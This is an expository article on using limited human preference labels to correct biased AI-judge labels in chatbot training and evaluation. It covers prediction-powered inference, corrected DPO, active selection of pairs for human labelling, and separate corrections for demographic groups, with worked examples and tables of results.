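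Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday questions. The researchers had selected the answers to represent different values, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all of their answers were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

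The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. They took questions from PRISM and prepared several sets of candidate answers. For each set, an AI judge picked the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on those choices.

| Candidate answers | How often the trained model expressed the value better than the original |
|---|---|
| Written independently by one model | Close to chance |
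| Written independently by 21 models | Close to chance |
| Written together by one model, asked for diverse values | About 70% to 90% |

These results are for the methods that retrain the model. The judge was the same throughout, so its errors can't explain the difference. It also scored the finished models, and people might have noticed a smaller change. But the comparison shows that the original problem was the choice of answers, and that asking for four responses representing diverse values fixed much of it. Using 21 models did not help, because they mostly gave the same kind of answer.

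Researchers still dispute how similar language models' answers are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* argued that they are strikingly uniform and that the remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of its main results and found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though this doesn't settle the question. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, which fits the results of Zhang and colleagues.

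Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant took part in 26 conversations, so researchers can study both disagreement over one prompt and the habits of one person. Shenfeld and colleagues lacked this kind of overlap. However, a language model still wrote the responses, and a participant who wanted something different could only pick the closest of the four.

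## Correcting synthetic labels with a human sample

A developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels can use them to estimate the error in a much larger set of AI labels. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's. An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and picks the new chatbot's in 70% of them. The developer then draws another 400 pairs at random from the same source and has both the judge and a person label each one. On these 400, the judge picks the new chatbot 69% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge therefore overrates the new chatbot by about 11 points, and subtracting this from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

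Let $\hat Y$ be the judge's label and $Y$ the person's, with 1 for A and 0 for B. With $N$ pairs that have only an AI label and $n$ that have both, the estimate is:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-\hat Y_j)$$

Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the method gives the right answer on average however bad the judge is, but only if the pairs with human labels come from the same population as the rest and the judge has not learned from those labels. If it has, its errors on those pairs will look too small.

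The formula corrects only the average. About 7,000 of the AI labels favour A, and the developer still doesn't know which of them people would reverse.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

When the two sets of pairs are separate, the variance of the estimate has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-\hat Y)}{n}$$

More AI labels reduce only the first part. Suppose only the judge picks A on 13% of pairs and only the person picks A on 2%, so they disagree on 15%. The average difference between their labels is then 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11, and the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.11², or about 0.138.

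| AI labels | Pairs with both labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 (human labels only) | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2.36 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 1.04 |

Going from ten thousand AI labels to a million hardly helps, while four times as many human labels nearly halve the error.

If the judge and the person disagree on 27% of pairs instead (19% and 8%), the correction is still 11 points, but the standard error with 10,000 AI labels rises to 2.58 points, so the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. A 27% disagreement rate is realistic, since AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators disagreed with the human majority on 35% of pairs.

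A tuned version avoids the problem by giving the judge less influence. It starts from the human average and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between the judge's two averages:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_N - \bar{\hat Y}_n\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. When the judge's labels are plentiful, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. With 27% disagreement, this is about 0.47, which gives an estimate of 58.5%. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), this method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the human and judge labels. The reduction is 19% when the judge and the person disagree on 27% of pairs, and 49% when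 they disagree on 15%.

Savings on real surveys have been smaller. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had four fairly small language models answer questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court in place of the respondents. Averaged over the three questions, the synthetic estimates were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With a simple correction based on 100 human answers, each estimate was only as precise as one from 27 to 86 human answers alone. With a tuned correction based on the same number of answers, each was as precise as one from 101 to 114. The correction removed most of the models' bias, but it saved at most 14 interviews.

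### Correcting the training objective

Chatbot developers usually want to train on the labels rather than estimate a percentage. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same correction to training. For any two answers to a prompt, it assumes that a person and the AI judge each have their own probability of preferring the first. The difference between these probabilities can vary from pair to pair, so a judge may be unbiased on short answers but biased towards long ones.

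The framework's main method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let $m$ measure how far training has shifted the chatbot towards answer A and away from B, compared with where it started. For a single pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

$$\ell(m,\text{A}) = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} \qquad\qquad \ell(m,\text{B}) = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

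The corrected objective is the average loss on the AI labels, minus the amount by which using AI labels changes the loss on the pairs that people also labelled:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(m_i,\hat Y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell(m_j,\hat Y_j)-\ell(m_j,Y_j)\right]$$

The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree, and pushes the chatbot towards the person's choice when they disagree. The weight $w_j$ is again a ratio: the pair's frequency in the AI-labelled set divided by its frequency in the human-labelled set.

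Suppose all the pairs in the opening example were alike, with every weight equal to 1. The corrected objective becomes 0.59 times the loss for A plus 0.41 times the loss for B, so training converges to a 59% preference for A. Naive mixing, which adds the 400 human labels to the 10,000 AI labels, converges to 69.5% because the AI labels outnumber the human ones 25 to 1.

The guarantees assume that both sets share the same kinds of prompts, that the Bradley-Terry formula holds, and that any answer that could appear in the AI-labelled set has some chance of appearing in the human-labelled one. The framework also treats human comparisons as independent of each other. Because it assigns each pair a single human probability, in the earlier 60/40 example it would correct the judge towards 58%, a probability that nobody in the example holds.

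In the tests, the researchers deliberately biased the AI judges, for example towards longer summaries, and gave each method reliable labels for 20% of the data. These are the resulting chatbots' win rates, against the starting model for film reviews and against existing answers for the other tasks:

| Task | Naive mixing | Corrected DPO | Reliable labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
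| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. On summaries, it did about as well with 10% reliable labels (73.4%) as naive mixing did with 30% (72.5%). The gain on dialogue was only slightly larger than the 1.9-point margin of error on each win rate, and that margin doesn't account for differences between training runs.

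Models rather than people supplied the "reliable" labels in these tests. A sentiment model labelled the reviews, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the data for the other tasks, and the same models judged the results in the table. The experiments therefore show that a sample of labels from one model can partly correct another model's bias. Correcting a judge towards human labels is probably harder, because people disagree with one another.

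The framework's second method drops the Bradley-Terry formula and directly estimates how often people would prefer the new chatbot's answers to the old one's. It was less dependable. With 30% reliable labels, its summaries scored about the same as those from naive mixing when Claude Haiku judged them (68.2% versus 67.9%) and worse when a GPT model did (63.5% versus 68.8%).

### Choosing what people label

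Human labels may be more useful on some pairs than on others. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has a language model label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and ranks the pairs by how closely the reward model's scores match the labels. The program automatically reverses the labels with the largest mismatches, and people label the pairs with the next largest. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels that seem most likely to be correct, and the cycle repeats.

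With human labels for 6% of a dialogue dataset, this raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 74.7% to 89.6%. Chatbots trained on the resulting data had these win rates over the starting model, according to an AI judge:

| Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% |
| AI, with 6% from people chosen at random | 52.5% |
| AI, with 6% from people chosen by the ranking | 58.1% |
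| People only | 55.7% |

Xu and colleagues think their method beat the full human labels because it filtered out noise and bias. That may well be true, but they also assume a single true preference for each pair. Their final reward model relabels the entire dataset, so every pair gets one winner even if a third of people would consistently choose the other answer.

Choosing difficult pairs also biases the simple estimator, because the judge usually makes larger errors on them. The standard fix is to select pairs with known probabilities and weight each pair by the inverse of its probability, so that a pair with a 2% chance of selection counts 50 times. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) sets the probabilities from the model's stated confidence. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that this often made the estimates less precise,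 because a confident mistake is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is. The paper's more cautious version was almost never worse than choosing at random.

Human labels can also improve the AI labels themselves. Before labelling a pair, the AI judges in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) are given similar pairs that people have already labelled.

### One correction for two groups

The corrected figure of 59% can be right for the population as a whole even if it is wrong for every person in it. Suppose three quarters of people choose A 69% of the time and the other quarter choose it 29% of the time. The average is 59%, but neither group chooses A at that rate, and the judge gives the same 70% for both.

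| Share choosing A | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 29% | 59% |
| AI judge | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One correction for everyone | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| A separate correction for each group | 69% | 29% | 59% |

The shared correction makes the average exact, but it increases the judge's error for the larger group, which is three quarters of the people, from one point to ten. It reduces the error for the smaller group from 41 points to 30.

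More human labels would not help as long as the developer pools them. Mozer proves this for comparisons between two groups, such as essays by students who did and didn't take a writing course. A pooled correction adds the same amount to both groups' scores, so it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one from the other, and the full difference between the judge's errors on the two groups remains. Correcting each group separately solves the problem, and Mozer notes that survey statisticians do this routinely.

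A judge given a demographic profile still needs separate corrections. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that profiles had little effect on average only because they moved the judge's labels closer to some groups' labels and further from others'.

### How many people each group needs

If 400 human labels give acceptable precision for the whole population, each group needs roughly 400 of its own, assuming that the judge's errors vary about as much in every group. The total depends on whether the developer can recruit by group or has to sample at random until the smallest group is large enough:

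| Groups | Labels if recruited by group | Labels if sampled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 400 | 400 |
| Two groups, 75% and 25% | 800 | 1,600 |
| Two groups, 90% and 10% | 800 | 4,000 |
| 40 equal groups | 16,000 | about 16,000 |

Two genders, four age bands and five regions already make forty groups. To measure the difference between two groups as precisely as each group's own average, the developer needs twice as many labels from each.

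These figures also assume one label per person. If 40 people each label ten pairs, and the judge's errors on one person's labels have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 labels are only as informative as about 143 labels from different people (400/(1 + 9 × 0.2)). People's lasting habits, which are the reason for separate corrections, also make each extra label from the same person less informative.

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) collect more of their limited human labels from the groups whose ratings the AI predicts worst. In their tests on ratings of how polite or offensive a text was, the AI did worst for raters aged 50 and over. For politeness, their method raised the average number of labels from this group from 9.2 to 12.2, and the error in the group's estimated average fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points. But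 the average error across the three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points, and for offensiveness it rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Moving labels between groups improves one group's estimate but worsens another's, and a dozen labels are too few for any group.

With so few labels, the AI may be the better guide. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that a language model can match a small crowd at estimating the average view of a large, varied group, because a handful of members may represent only part of it. For close-knit groups that the model knows mostly through stereotypes, people remain the better source. A smaller human sample also requires a more accurate model for the correction to help. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues cite a proof that the tuned correction beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the model's labels and the human labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$,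 where $n$ is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.05 with 400 labels and 0.25 with 18.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a November 2026 review, likewise concludes that human answers can correct some averages but that small groups need separate evaluation. The developer must also know which groups to evaluate separately, and age or region may be poor predictors of what people want.

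### What neither set contains

A human sample can reveal a behaviour that the synthetic data lacks. If 20% of real customers complain after a mistake and no simulated ones do, the estimator will correct the complaint rate from zero to 20%. But the simulated conversations still won't contain any complaints for a chatbot to learn from, and reweighting can't add any.

If an answer appears only in the AI-labelled set, nobody can measure the judge's error on it. If an answer is rare in the human set, its weight can be very large. The framework's second method therefore limits weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, but this leaves some of the bias in place, because an answer that should have a weight of 10 gets only 1.25.

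The developer cannot tell from the data that a behaviour is missing from both sets. If neither set includes a faith-based reply to a grieving user, the judge and the people could agree on every pair, and the correction would be zero. A request that occurs in one in 1,000 real conversations has a 67% chance of being absent from a random sample of 400, and one that occurs in one in 200 has a 13% chance. A larger random sample would eventually include the request, but a reply that no model writes will appear only if the developer asks people to write their own.
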